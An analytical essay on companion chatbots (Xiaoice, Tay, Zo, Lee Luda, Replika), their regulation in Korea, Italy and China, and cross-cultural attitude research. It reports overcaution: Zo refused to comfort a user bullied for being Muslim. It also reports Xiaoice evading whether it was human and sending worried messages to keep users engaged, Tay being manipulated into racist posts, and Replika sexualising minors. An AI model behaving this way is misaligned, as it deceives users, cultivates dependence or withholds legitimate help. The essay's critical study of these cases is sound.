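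Xiaoice's replies did not always follow the honesty rule. In the conversation the designers chose to illustrate a growing emotional bond, the user asks whether Xiaoice is human, and it tells him that he will know after chatting more. When he asks whether it is a chatbot, it replies, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". Chen interviewed a 20-year-old student who had fallen in love with a Xiaoice character and took months to realise that no real person was behind it. Li acknowledged that such suspicions were common.

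Xiaoice also sent messages unprompted. Another young man, who had started using it at 16, told Sixth Tone that when he didn't write as usual, Xiaoice sent a message asking him to write when he was free and adding, "I'm very worried." The designers tested conversation-lengthening features on live users, but they report no similar test of whether a safeguard reduced dependence. Under China's 2026 rules, providers may no longer make dependence a goal of their service.

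### Rinna, Tay, Zo and Ruuh

Microsoft used SimSimi, a Korean chatbot from 2002, as the benchmark for the first version of Xiaoice. Panda Ichiro, a Japanese chatbot that told jokes when it did not understand a message, inspired Xiaoice's humour and topic manager. Microsoft then used the design for chatbots in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia.

The Japanese version, Rinna, appeared on the messaging app LINE in late July 2015. It wrote in schoolgirl slang, and its profile picture showed a girl in school uniform with her back to the camera. The Japan Times (2015) reported that some young men were soon declaring their love for it. Within weeks Microsoft was promoting Rinna's technology to companies that wanted to reach LINE's users, according to a later Japan Times article (2015). Rinna could also send someone a grocery coupon if it detected a need in conversation, and its designers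 boasted that more people acted on these offers than on ordinary advertising. In 2019 Rinna "graduated" from high school and signed a recording contract with the music company Avex, which said Rinna had 7.8 million users.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, the first American version of Xiaoice, on Twitter and several messaging apps. Tay had the manner of a teenage girl. Fortune (2016) reports that Microsoft wanted to find out whether a chatbot like Xiaoice would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". Users organised to feed it racist and sexist messages, and it began to produce similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours and apologised.

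Microsoft was more cautious with Zo, another chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, which it released on the messaging app Kik in December 2016. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* cites a report that Zo appeared to be based on Xiaoice. Zo refused to discuss politics, including Brexit and Black Lives Matter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

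Zo's filters also interfered with its emotional purpose, because a teenager who wanted comfort about religious bullying would have got less of it than one who left out the reason. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes repeated conversations with Zo over more than a year, until July 2018. Zo replied sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes" and asked what had happened, but when told that the bullying was "for being Muslim", it said that it had no interest in talking about religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted cheerfully about going to church. After Quartz asked about these replies, Microsoft softened Zo's reaction to some of the words.

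Microsoft launched Ruuh in India in February 2017. BetaNews' *Microsoft launches English-speaking chatbot in India* (2017) describes an English-only chatbot that talked about topics such as Bollywood, music, humour and travel.

Localisation mostly affected names, apps, slang and topics. The topic manager took its material from popular local sites, such as Instagram in the United States and the review site Douban in China. The persona changed much less, since Xiaoice, Rinna, Tay and Zo were all teenage girls. That consistency probably reflects one company's taste and habits more than a preference shared by Chinese, Japanese and American users.

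### Censorship, the split from Microsoft and virtual partners

The Chinese company Tencent introduced the chatbots Xiaoice and BabyQ on its messaging service QQ in March 2017, according to BBC News' *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*. By early August it had taken both offline, after users circulated images in which BabyQ answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Xiaoice had told a user that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping, was to move to the United States.

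Tencent told Li and Jourdan, for *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017), that the chatbots would "undergo adjustments", but the company would not explain why. Liu wrote in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it was unclear whether the government had ordered the removal or Tencent had acted on its own. When Li and Jourdan tried the version of Xiaoice still on WeChat, it said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. Asked about Taiwan, it replied, "What are your dark intentions?"

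Xiaoice later returned to QQ but disappeared from WeChat in 2019. Sixth Tone links such setbacks to sexual as well as political content. It cites a user's complaint that the chatbot kept sending photos of scantily dressed women. Li Di did not comment on the WeChat removal. He said on a podcast that the company had built "an enormous filter system" to keep Xiaoice away from certain subjects, particularly sex and politics, and that this made it "dumber". The same system screened for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts.

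Some long-standing users felt that the filter had damaged their relationship with Xiaoice. One asked Sixth Tone to tell Li that the company had used them "as tools" to make the chatbot clever, and begged him not to take it away. Content control therefore affected users' emotional relationships with Xiaoice even where officials had no objection to emotional companionship.

On 13 July 2020 Microsoft announced that it would turn Xiaoice into a separate company, with Harry Shum, Microsoft's former head of AI research, as chairman and Li as chief executive. According to Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020), Microsoft kept an investment and licensed the technology to the new firm. Yicai Global reported that Rinna would continue under a Japanese subsidiary.

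Microsoft said it spun off Xiaoice because it wanted faster local innovation. Li gave a similar reason in an interview that KrASIA published, saying he envied the freedom of Chinese rivals to advertise and run promotions. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) adds that poor relations between China and the United States probably hastened the spin-off. These reasons could all be true, and none depends on American users having rejected emotional chatbots. Caixin expected the split to eliminate 130 to 140 full-time jobs, about two thirds of the staff. One investor valued the new company at around $700 million.

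In August 2020 the new company let users create their own partner and choose its name, gender, appearance and personality. Chen describes the version on WeChat, where Xiaoice's virtual partners were available again. The designers had always tracked how much people talked to Xiaoice, and now users also earned points for interacting. The points unlocked features such as the partner's own social media page and virtual holidays on which the couple could pose for selfies. The relationship also had intimacy levels, up to three hearts.

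Li called the AI partners a "rebound" that supported people until they found a human partner. Many users told Sixth Tone they disagreed. A 26-year-old manager in Beijing, who had designed a mature boyfriend after a painful break-up, told Chen that "he will always be there". As of August 2021, during a broad crackdown on Chinese technology companies, regulators had not targeted Xiaoice.

### What the comparison shows about culture

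Microsoft had released related chatbots in several countries within a few years, almost like an experiment on culture, and commentators treated it as one as soon as Tay failed. SoraNews24 (2016) contrasted Tay with Rinna, which had spent the same month complaining about hay fever and talking about anime, and suggested that each country got the chatbot its internet culture deserved. Others compared Tay with the gentler Xiaoice. Santa Clara University quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who thought Chinese censorship might have protected Xiaoice, because censors delete offensive messages and people restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts.

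Censorship is a better explanation than national character, but it is also incomplete. Xiaoice still caused political and sexual scandals in China. More importantly, Tay was easy for American users to corrupt. Its "repeat after me" function let anyone dictate a tweet, and it absorbed new material at once. Quartz describes another English-language chatbot, Mitsuku, which organised trolls tried and failed to corrupt several times. Its makers required a human supervisor to approve anything it learned before Mitsuku could use the material with other people.

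The cleanest comparison is between Tay and Zo, which Microsoft released in the United States within nine months of each other. American culture can hardly have changed in that time, but Microsoft had changed the safeguards, and users got a prim chatbot instead of an abusive one. The comparison is imperfect because Zo started on a single messaging app, while Tay also posted publicly on Twitter. Still, if design can make so much difference within one country, the contrast between Tay and Xiaoice is very weak evidence that Americans and Chinese people differ.

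Rinna's anime-loving persona is also weak evidence of a national trait, because the designers' sample user in China talks to Xiaoice about *Inuyasha*, a Japanese comic.

The deployments show that people in more than one country could become strongly attached to a chatbot. Microsoft claimed in 2015 that a quarter of Xiaoice's users, around 10 million people, had said "I love you" to it (The Next Web, 2020). Young men in Japan said the same to Rinna within weeks. An American user kept up one conversation for 23 hours and 43 minutes, longer than the Japanese record of 17 hours and 7 minutes. These records show that East Asians are not the only people who become absorbed in a chatbot, but each record concerns one person, so they don't show how common this is.

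The designers published only one average CPS for each generation, although a figure for each country would have been more useful. The average stayed at 23 after Xiaoice expanded to India and Indonesia, but people there may have had shorter conversations than Chinese users. For example, if China accounted for 90 per cent of sessions and had a CPS of 24, the overall figure would be 23 even if the other countries averaged only 14.

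The audience could also vary within one country. Sixth Tone described Xiaoice's fans in 2020 as mostly male and often poor. A year later, Chen found thousands of young women discussing their virtual boyfriends on forums devoted to Xiaoice. Neither article includes data on how the audience changed, and women had presumably used the chatbot before then. But anyone who judged Chinese demand for AI companions by Xiaoice's original persona, a teenage girl, would probably have missed that many women wanted a virtual boyfriend.

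## The first interventions by regulators, 2021 to 2023

No country had a law about emotional chatbots when regulators first acted on them. South Korea and Italy used data protection law. China wrote new rules, but mainly for content feeds, fake videos and text generators. A regulator using an existing law can punish only what that law prohibits, so the early cases reflect which laws were available at least as much as what each society objected to.

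### Lee Luda and the private messages

Scatter Lab, a Seoul company that later made the character-chat app Zeta, released the chatbot Lee Luda (also written "Iruda") on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old student, similar in age to Xiaoice's 18-year-old girl. It gained more than 750,000 users in under a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. In early January 2021, people complained that it made vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Some users had also been sexually harassing the chatbot and sharing tips for doing so. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda that month.

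None of this gave the authorities an obvious case, because a chatbot has no legal rights that a user could violate by harassing it, and South Korea had no general anti-discrimination law. But the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, could examine where Luda's training data came from, and it opened an investigation on 12 January 2021.

Scatter Lab had taken the material from two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed people's conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk for signs of romantic interest. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database from which Luda selected its replies, so a user could receive words that a real woman had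 once sent to her boyfriend. Xiaoice also reused stored sentences, but most of them came from its own conversations.

On 28 April 2021, the commission announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. The central one concerned consent. To log in to the two apps, users had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development". The commission held that nobody could have foreseen from this phrase that their messages would go into a chatbot, so Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim lists the company's failure to pseudonymise the messages in the reply database as a second main ground.

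Scatter Lab had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names, 34 locations and the relationships between the people writing. It faced accusations of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without parental consent, because none of its services checked users' ages.

The penalty was 103.3 million won, or about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides it into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. The total is roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages went into the training data. This was the first time the commission had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Its chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

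The decision treated Luda only as a privacy problem. If Scatter Lab had described its plans clearly, obtained explicit consent and disguised the messages, it could have released the same affectionate student character. Campaigners had wanted more. In January, Asia Business Daily reported that a group of organisations was calling for "realistic and clear legal norms" to control AI, arguing that ethical conduct should not depend on companies' goodwill. Korean law has since become more permissive about using personal information to develop AI, the issue in Scatter Lab's case. In August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that creates a lawful basis for such use in the public interest, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). A chatbot built for flirting would probably have trouble meeting the public-interest requirement.

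### Italy's order against Replika

Replika, made by the Californian company Luka, generates a "virtual friend" that the user can set up as a friend, partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power to stop Luka from processing the data of anyone in Italy. The reasons are in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023).

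Journalists had tested the app and found that it gave children sexual replies. The Garante established that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and that it did not block those who said they were under age. The age rules also conflicted, because the app stores rated Replika as suitable for people over 17, while Luka's terms banned only children under 13 and allowed older children with a parent's permission. User reviews give some independent support. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), an analysis of complaints about Replika, includes one from a user who reported that the chatbot kept sexualising them after they had mentioned being a minor. Only 23 people in that analysis, or 2.9 per cent, complained about role-play at all, so it confirms that the problem occurred but gives little indication of how often.

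The Garante then had to show that this breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as needing the data to fulfil a contract with the user. The Garante argued that Luka could not rely on this basis for Italian minors, because they cannot make a contract for a service of this kind. Luka's privacy policy did not make clear what other basis it might have, so the Garante concluded that processing children's data was unlawful. Because Luka had no means of telling children from adults, the Garante suspended processing for everybody in Italy.

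One passage went further. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve one's mood, calm anxiety and look for love. The Garante found that these features could increase the risks to emotionally vulnerable people, since they mostly amounted to "actions on an individual's mood". Here a regulator came close to objecting to emotional companionship as such, for adults as well as children. But no article of the GDPR prohibits acting on someone's mood, and the thought had little practical effect. When the Garante agreed in June 2023 to lift the suspension, it set six conditions:

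- an updated privacy policy, shown before registration;
- an age gate on every registration page;
- a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the app had turned away could not immediately enter a different date of birth;
- an easy way for users to exercise their data rights;
- a plan for keeping out people under 18;
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate content.

Only the last of the six conditions offers much to a fragile adult, and only if that adult objects to what the chatbot writes, since someone who has grown too fond of it has nothing to report. Luka promised Italians a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, and none of the conditions prevented the romantic content.

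### The end of erotic role-play

In the same month as the Italian order, Replikas everywhere stopped erotic role-play, which had been a feature for paying subscribers. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, interviewed Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old in Denver who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app. She began to rebuff him without warning. He called her "a shell of her former self" and was heartbroken because he thought she was aware of the change. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

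Accounts differ on whether Italy's order caused the removal. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the order. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that it had nothing to do with the order or with pressure from investors, and that she wanted to limit the app to "PG-13 romance". On 24 March Luka gave the feature back to customers who had joined before 1 February. Kuyda announced this on Facebook as an option to return to the earlier version, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. A week later, Luka described the same arrangement to the Garante as a restriction, listing it among the steps it had taken with reference to the order. The Garante had not asked for this restriction. Its order covered only users in Italy, and its complaint about sexual content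 concerned children and vulnerable people.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone. The forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before 3 February, and about 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. Because the forums also became busier, the proportions matter more than the totals. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. It also fell slightly around a different Replika update in June 2023. Sadness became the most frequent emotion in the posts, although its lead over anger, fear and surprise was not statistically significant.

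This is good evidence that something upset users that February, but weaker evidence of what it was, because the researchers divided the posts at 3 February, the day the Garante publicised its order. Some of the early unhappiness may have been about the ban or about Luka's silence.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard Business School working paper, presumably a version of the same study, for a fivefold rise in the share of posts related to mental health, from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. If those percentages refer to the same set of posts, they mean about 4 posts before the update and 63 after it. The rise is real but starts from a very small number, and a forum post about mental health does not establish that the user has a disorder.

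In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. The users rated how much they expected to mourn Replika at 64 out of 100, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Luka helped recruit them through its official channels, so they were presumably among its keener customers.

The harm the researchers measured fell largely on users whose companions had changed overnight, and it was not the harm the Garante had set out to prevent. Data protection law gave these users no right to notice, an explanation or the return of their old companions. Tong reports that Replika's former head of AI said the company had put more emphasis on sexual role-play once it saw that this could raise subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this. If he was right, Luka had encouraged users' attachment, profited from it and then cut it off, and no regulator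 in 2023 had a rule against any of these actions.

### The fine, two years later

The Garante finished its case on 10 April 2025. Its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) confirms three groups of violations as of February 2023: Luka had not identified the legal basis for each use of personal data, its privacy policy was incomplete and misleading, and it had no way of checking ages. The Garante's May 2025 press release, *AI*, reports a €5 million fine and announces a new investigation into how Luka trained its model.

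The Garante dropped one charge, that Luka had ignored the GDPR's rules on children's consent. It accepted that Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors", so Luka did not need a legal basis for serving them. This reasoning is odd because it lets a company escape the rules on serving children by declaring that it does not serve them, though the company remains liable for failing to keep them out.

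Luka's age checks were still failing in 2025. The Garante's technicians found that a child could register with a false date of birth, enter the true one later and keep the account. The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a browser's private mode. The app asked users to confirm their age only if they explicitly said they were under 18, so it would presumably have missed indirect signs such as a mention of ninth-grade homework.

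Luka appealed, and the Garante's press release describes the appeal as pending. The appeal could be affected by a March 2026 ruling in which the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. As ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains, OpenAI had gained a recognised Irish establishment while the case was open, and from then on only the Irish regulator could decide it. Luka told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands but produced no documents to prove this. Unless it can prove this in court, the OpenAI ruling probably won't help it.

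### China's three sets of rules

China's regulators took a different route. They wrote general rules for algorithms and synthetic content, which applied to companions along with much else.

| Rules on | In force from | Main duties | Clause closest to companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | File details of the algorithm; let users switch off personalised recommendations | No algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending |
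| Deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video) | 10 January 2023 | Label synthetic content; verify users' identities; obtain consent before altering a person's face or voice | A conspicuous label on dialogue that simulates a human being, if it could mislead the public |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Security assessment and filing; lawful training data; content limits | Measures to prevent minors from relying too much on the service or becoming addicted |

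The filing duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must give the regulator the algorithm's name, type and field of use, along with a self-assessment report. The provider doesn't have to show that a virtual companion is good for its users. Filing gives officials an overview of what is on the market and a company to contact when something goes wrong. The later rules reuse this system.

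Labelling is more directly relevant to companions. It could clearly have helped the student who mistook a Xiaoice character for a real person. But a label only tells users what they are talking to, and many devoted users already know, as Butterworth always knew that Lily Rose was software.

The generative AI rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and friendliness. In practice the clause introduces a list of forbidden content, such as incitement against the state, ethnic hatred and pornography. Much of this was familiar to companies like Xiaoice's, which already filtered out politics and sex. Italy's Garante objected to sexual replies because children might receive them, whereas Chinese providers may not offer pornographic role-play to anyone, under an older obscenity rule that would apply equally to a novel.

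Half a sentence in Article 10 covers emotional reliance. It requires providers to take effective measures to prevent minors from over-relying on generative AI or becoming addicted to it, but does not define over-reliance or name any measures. The April 2023 draft covered all users, but by July the duty applied only to minors. Dependence among adults was not covered again until the 2026 measures on human-like services, which supplement these rules.

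The 2022 clause on addictive algorithms had no age limit and covered algorithms that generate content as well as those that rank it. Read literally, it might have applied to a chatbot like Xiaoice, whose designers kept whatever features made conversations longer, though the drafters were probably thinking of video feeds and shopping apps.

### What the borrowed laws could not reach

Suppose a divorced man of forty signs up for a companion app. He has read and consented to a clear privacy policy and proved his age, and a label at the top of the screen identifies the companion as an AI. A year later he talks to it for four hours a night and has stopped answering his brother's calls. None of the grounds that the Korean and Italian regulators relied on would apply to his provider. In China, the provider might at most have breached the addiction clause.

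Some users were emotionally dependent on chatbots before any of these cases. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes a study in which Laestadius and colleagues examined 582 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021. They found a form of emotional dependence in which users felt that the chatbot had its own needs and feelings and that they had to attend to them. Such a user may stay up late out of something like duty, a problem that age gates and consent forms don't address.

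Regulators had reasons to start with data and children. Consent and contractual capacity are settled legal concepts, and a missing age check is easy to prove. Harmful attachment between an adult and software had no legal definition in 2023, and any attempt to define it would have raised the objection that adults may choose their companions.

The pattern also counts against a simple cultural explanation. South Korea and Italy differ in religion, family life and experience with chatbots, yet both treated an emotional companion as a case of unlawful data processing, because their privacy regulators had the power to act and no other body clearly did. The distinctively Chinese element in China's rules is the state's concern with public opinion and obscenity, which long predates chatbots.

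## What surveys and experiments found about attitudes, 2023 to 2026

Psychologists have tried to measure how people feel about emotional AI. Their earlier work dealt mostly with robots, and the results conflicted. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (2023), Yam, Tan and colleagues cite some comparisons in which people from the East reacted more positively to machines than people from the West, and others that found the opposite. Researchers have since turned to chatbots and begun to test explanations for the differences.

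### Imagining a friendship with a chatbot

In *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, Setionago (2025) reports on two studies by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, with 1,659 participants in total. For the first, the researchers recruited 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent.

The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend and a stranger. They then all read the same text conversation between "Participant A" and a partner. The researchers told a random group of students that the partner was a chatbot and the rest that it was a person. They also told the students that Participant A felt very emotionally connected to the partner and could imagine a lasting friendship. The students rated how much they approved of this and how unnerved they felt.

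Both groups preferred people to chatbots, but the students of East Asian descent did so less strongly. They expected to enjoy talking to a friend more than to a chatbot by 1.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 2.85 among students of European descent. The preference for a stranger over a chatbot was smaller, at 0.23 and 0.99 respectively. Both groups also approved less of Participant A's friendship if the friend was a chatbot, by 0.88 and 1.26 standard deviations, and felt more unnerved by it, by 0.62 and 0.99.

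The result on approval depends on which students are counted. Folk and colleagues excluded 244 students from these two groups who misidentified whether Participant A had been talking to a chatbot or a person. When the researchers included them, the groups no longer differed significantly in how much less they approved of a chatbot friend than of a human one. The other differences remained.

Upbringing may matter as well as ancestry. Students of East Asian descent who were born outside Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot conversation slightly more than those born there (averages of 2.83 and 2.56, d = 0.25). Folk and colleagues take this as support for the idea that Western culture is less favourable to social chatbots. But the difference could also arise because students who recently moved to Canada have fewer friends nearby or used a chatbot like Xiaoice in their home country.

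The second study compared 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States, who answered in their own languages. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. On all three measures, they expected Chinese and Japanese participants to distinguish less between chatbots and people than Americans did. Three of the six predictions held:

| Measure | China compared with the US | Japan compared with the US |
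|---|---|---|
| Expected enjoyment | Smaller distinction, as predicted | Smaller distinction, as predicted |
| Approval of someone else's friendship | Smaller distinction, as predicted | No significant difference |
| Feeling unnerved by it | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger. They approved of Participant A's friendship almost equally whether the friend was a chatbot or a person (d = 0.18), while Americans clearly preferred the person (d = 0.60). Japanese participants preferred the person much as Americans did, but they both approved more and felt more unnerved than Americans, whether the friend was a chatbot or a person. A survey that asked only about chatbots could therefore have made Japan look keener or warier than America, depending on whether it measured approval or unease.

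East Asian participants generally expected to enjoy the chatbot more and human company less. This result excludes people who failed an attention question, who made up about 34 per cent of participants in China, 29 per cent in Japan and 10 per cent in the United States. The significant differences between countries remained when the researchers included everyone.

### What a mediation analysis can show about cause

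Folk and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to anthropomorphism. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't. In the Canadian study, let X be 0 for a student of European descent and 1 for a student of East Asian descent. M is the student's rating of how conscious the average robot is, and Y is how much the student expects to enjoy a chatbot conversation. The analysis fits two equations:

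M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

The number a is the difference between the groups in M. The number b is how much Y rises with each extra point of M among students of the same descent. The i terms are constants and the e terms are errors. The part of the difference that runs through M is the product ab, and the total difference is

c = c′ + ab

In the Canadian data, beliefs about robot consciousness accounted for about 11 per cent of the difference in expected enjoyment (an indirect effect of 0.06 out of a total effect of 0.55). Folk and colleagues chose this one question after their full anthropomorphism scale gave no significant result, so the finding is more likely to be due to chance. The three-country study was a better test because the researchers registered the analysis beforehand and used a new eight-question scale of anthropomorphism towards technology. Chinese and Japanese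 participants both scored higher than Americans on this scale, and the higher scores accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment in both comparisons.

The calculation cannot show whether anthropomorphism leads to enjoyment or enjoyment leads to anthropomorphism. If a woman in Shanghai enjoyed talking to a companion app every evening for a year and so came to feel that somebody was there, her answers would increase ab just as much as if the anthropomorphism had come first. Advertising that presents chatbots as friends could also raise both. Folk and colleagues acknowledge that they measured everything at a single time, and they call for experiments that change people's anthropomorphism and then measure their attitudes.

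A mediation analysis is more useful for ruling explanations out. If two groups don't differ in a proposed mediator, it cannot explain the difference in their attitudes. Animism therefore cannot explain the difference found in Canada, where students of East Asian and European descent differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not significantly in their animist beliefs.

### Control over AI or connection with it

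An alternative explanation is that attitudes to AI depend on how people see themselves. Cultural psychologists distinguish an independent view of the self, in which people act on their surroundings, from an interdependent view, in which people see themselves as part of their surroundings and adjust to them. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, predicted that people from more interdependent cultures would want to connect with AI, while people from more independent ones would want to control it. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people, and expected African Americans, who tend to be familiar with both views, to fall in between.

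| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Would prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Would prefer AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

All three groups wanted control, and European and African Americans did not differ significantly on it. The differences over connection were larger. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random Chinese respondent would value connection more than a random European American about 79 per cent of the time. The two American groups also differed on connection, by 0.52 points, compared with 1.20 points between European Americans and Chinese. Treating Americans as one group would have hidden this difference and made the comparison with Chinese respondents depend on which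 Americans took part.

The survey is better evidence that attitudes differ than of why they differ. Ge and colleagues measured views of the self in a separate pilot survey by asking people to choose between pictures of arrows linking a person and the environment. Chinese respondents wanted the environment to have more influence on people than either American group did. But the main survey did not include this measure, so it cannot show whether people with more interdependent views of the self also wanted more connection.

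Each respondent read about one of six AI systems, including a home manager, a wildlife monitor and a factory inspector, but none of the six was a companion. Someone may want a sense of connection with such a system without wanting an AI companion. The Chinese respondents were younger than the Americans, and 70 per cent of the Chinese respondents were men, but the differences in attitudes remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

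### A million posts on Twitter and Weibo

In *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed social media posts instead of questionnaires. They collected 753,807 American tweets and 199,089 Chinese posts on Weibo that mentioned chatbots or voice assistants between July 2017 and January 2023. Software grouped the posts into topics, which the researchers sorted into themes. Social interactions, such as joking or flirting with an assistant, made up 16.8 per cent of the Chinese posts and 3.7 per cent of the American ones. For tasks such as setting an alarm, the figures were 10.9 and 44.2 per cent.

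The team then measured how warm, competent and likeable each type of chatbot seemed. Software represented every word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. For a group of products X, a set of warm words A and a set of cold words B, the warmth score was

s(X, A, B) = (average similarity of X to A − average similarity of X to B) / standard deviation of the similarities

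A positive score means people wrote about the products in much the same contexts as warm words. In the Chinese posts, voice assistants and assistants with a physical body came across as warmer and more competent, and the mood was generally positive. Americans were more ambivalent. In both countries, people felt more positive about chatbots they saw as warm.

The software could not assign a topic to most posts, so the themes cover only about 48 per cent of the tweets and 38 per cent of the Weibo posts. Political issues accounted for 2.2 per cent of the classified tweets and none of the classified Weibo posts. Their absence on Weibo probably reflects censorship more than a lack of interest. Censorship and users' caution may also have kept other complaints off Weibo, making Chinese attitudes look more positive than they were.

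The data also covered different products, since Replika was the only virtual companion in the American data and Xiaoice the only one in the Chinese data. If Weibo users sounded fonder of their companion, Microsoft's design of Xiaoice could be the reason. The data end only two months after ChatGPT appeared, so they mostly describe an older generation of assistants.

### Experiments with a working chatbot

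Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, came closer to the experiment that Folk and colleagues had called for. They first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics, such as food, and then rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

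Japan and South Korea formed a cluster with the United States and Germany, with an average score of 3.29, while participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98. This counts against the idea that East Asians are generally more inclined to see chatbots as human, which would predict higher scores in Japan and South Korea than in the Western countries. Each country had only 100 participants, apart from the United States with 200, so the averages for single countries are rough, but the difference between the two clusters is much more reliable.

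Participants also explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 per cent its speed, while fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. Yet 75 per cent had rated the chatbot as conscious on a scale in the questionnaire. Some people may form an opinion about machine consciousness only when a researcher asks for one, which is a reason to be cautious about the robot-consciousness question in the Canadian study. The percentages for the written answers are approximate because an AI model classified the answers and human raters often disagreed about the categories.

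In the second experiment, 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied two features:

- **Design:** the more humanlike version had a name and a picture of a person, wrote informally and took varying amounts of time to reply. The other had a robot picture and a neutral, steady manner.
- **Sociability:** the more sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and tasks.

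To measure trust through behaviour, the team used a game with real money. Each participant received 100 points and sent x of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled this amount, and the chatbot decided how many points, y, to return. The participant's payoff was

(100 − x) + y

Participants had reason to send a lot if they expected a fair return and to keep everything if they expected nothing back.

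The version with both humanlike features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the version with neither. People also sent it more messages (d = 0.25), but they entrusted it with almost the same number of points (d = 0.002). So a designer can make a chatbot seem more human, and get people to message it more, without making them trust it more. This weakens the general assumption that anthropomorphism makes people more favourable towards a chatbot in every way, though it doesn't refute Folk and colleagues, who asked about enjoyment and approval.

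The effects appeared to vary by country. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more engaged, more likely to say they trusted the chatbot and more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but low sociability made people less willing to use it again, less trusting and less inclined to see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may notice inauthenticity more quickly because they are familiar with humanlike machines. A simpler possibility is that informal Japanese from a stranger, without any warmth, seemed rude.

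These national results need to be replicated. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, enough to detect effects of about d = 0.40 but not smaller ones. The team also made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. Even if the features had no effect anywhere, about five of these estimates would be statistically significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the national results exploratory, but they also conclude that the effects are "culturally contingent", which is a stronger claim than the data support. Neither experiment included China, where Folk and colleagues found the most favourable attitudes, because participants there could not access the model.

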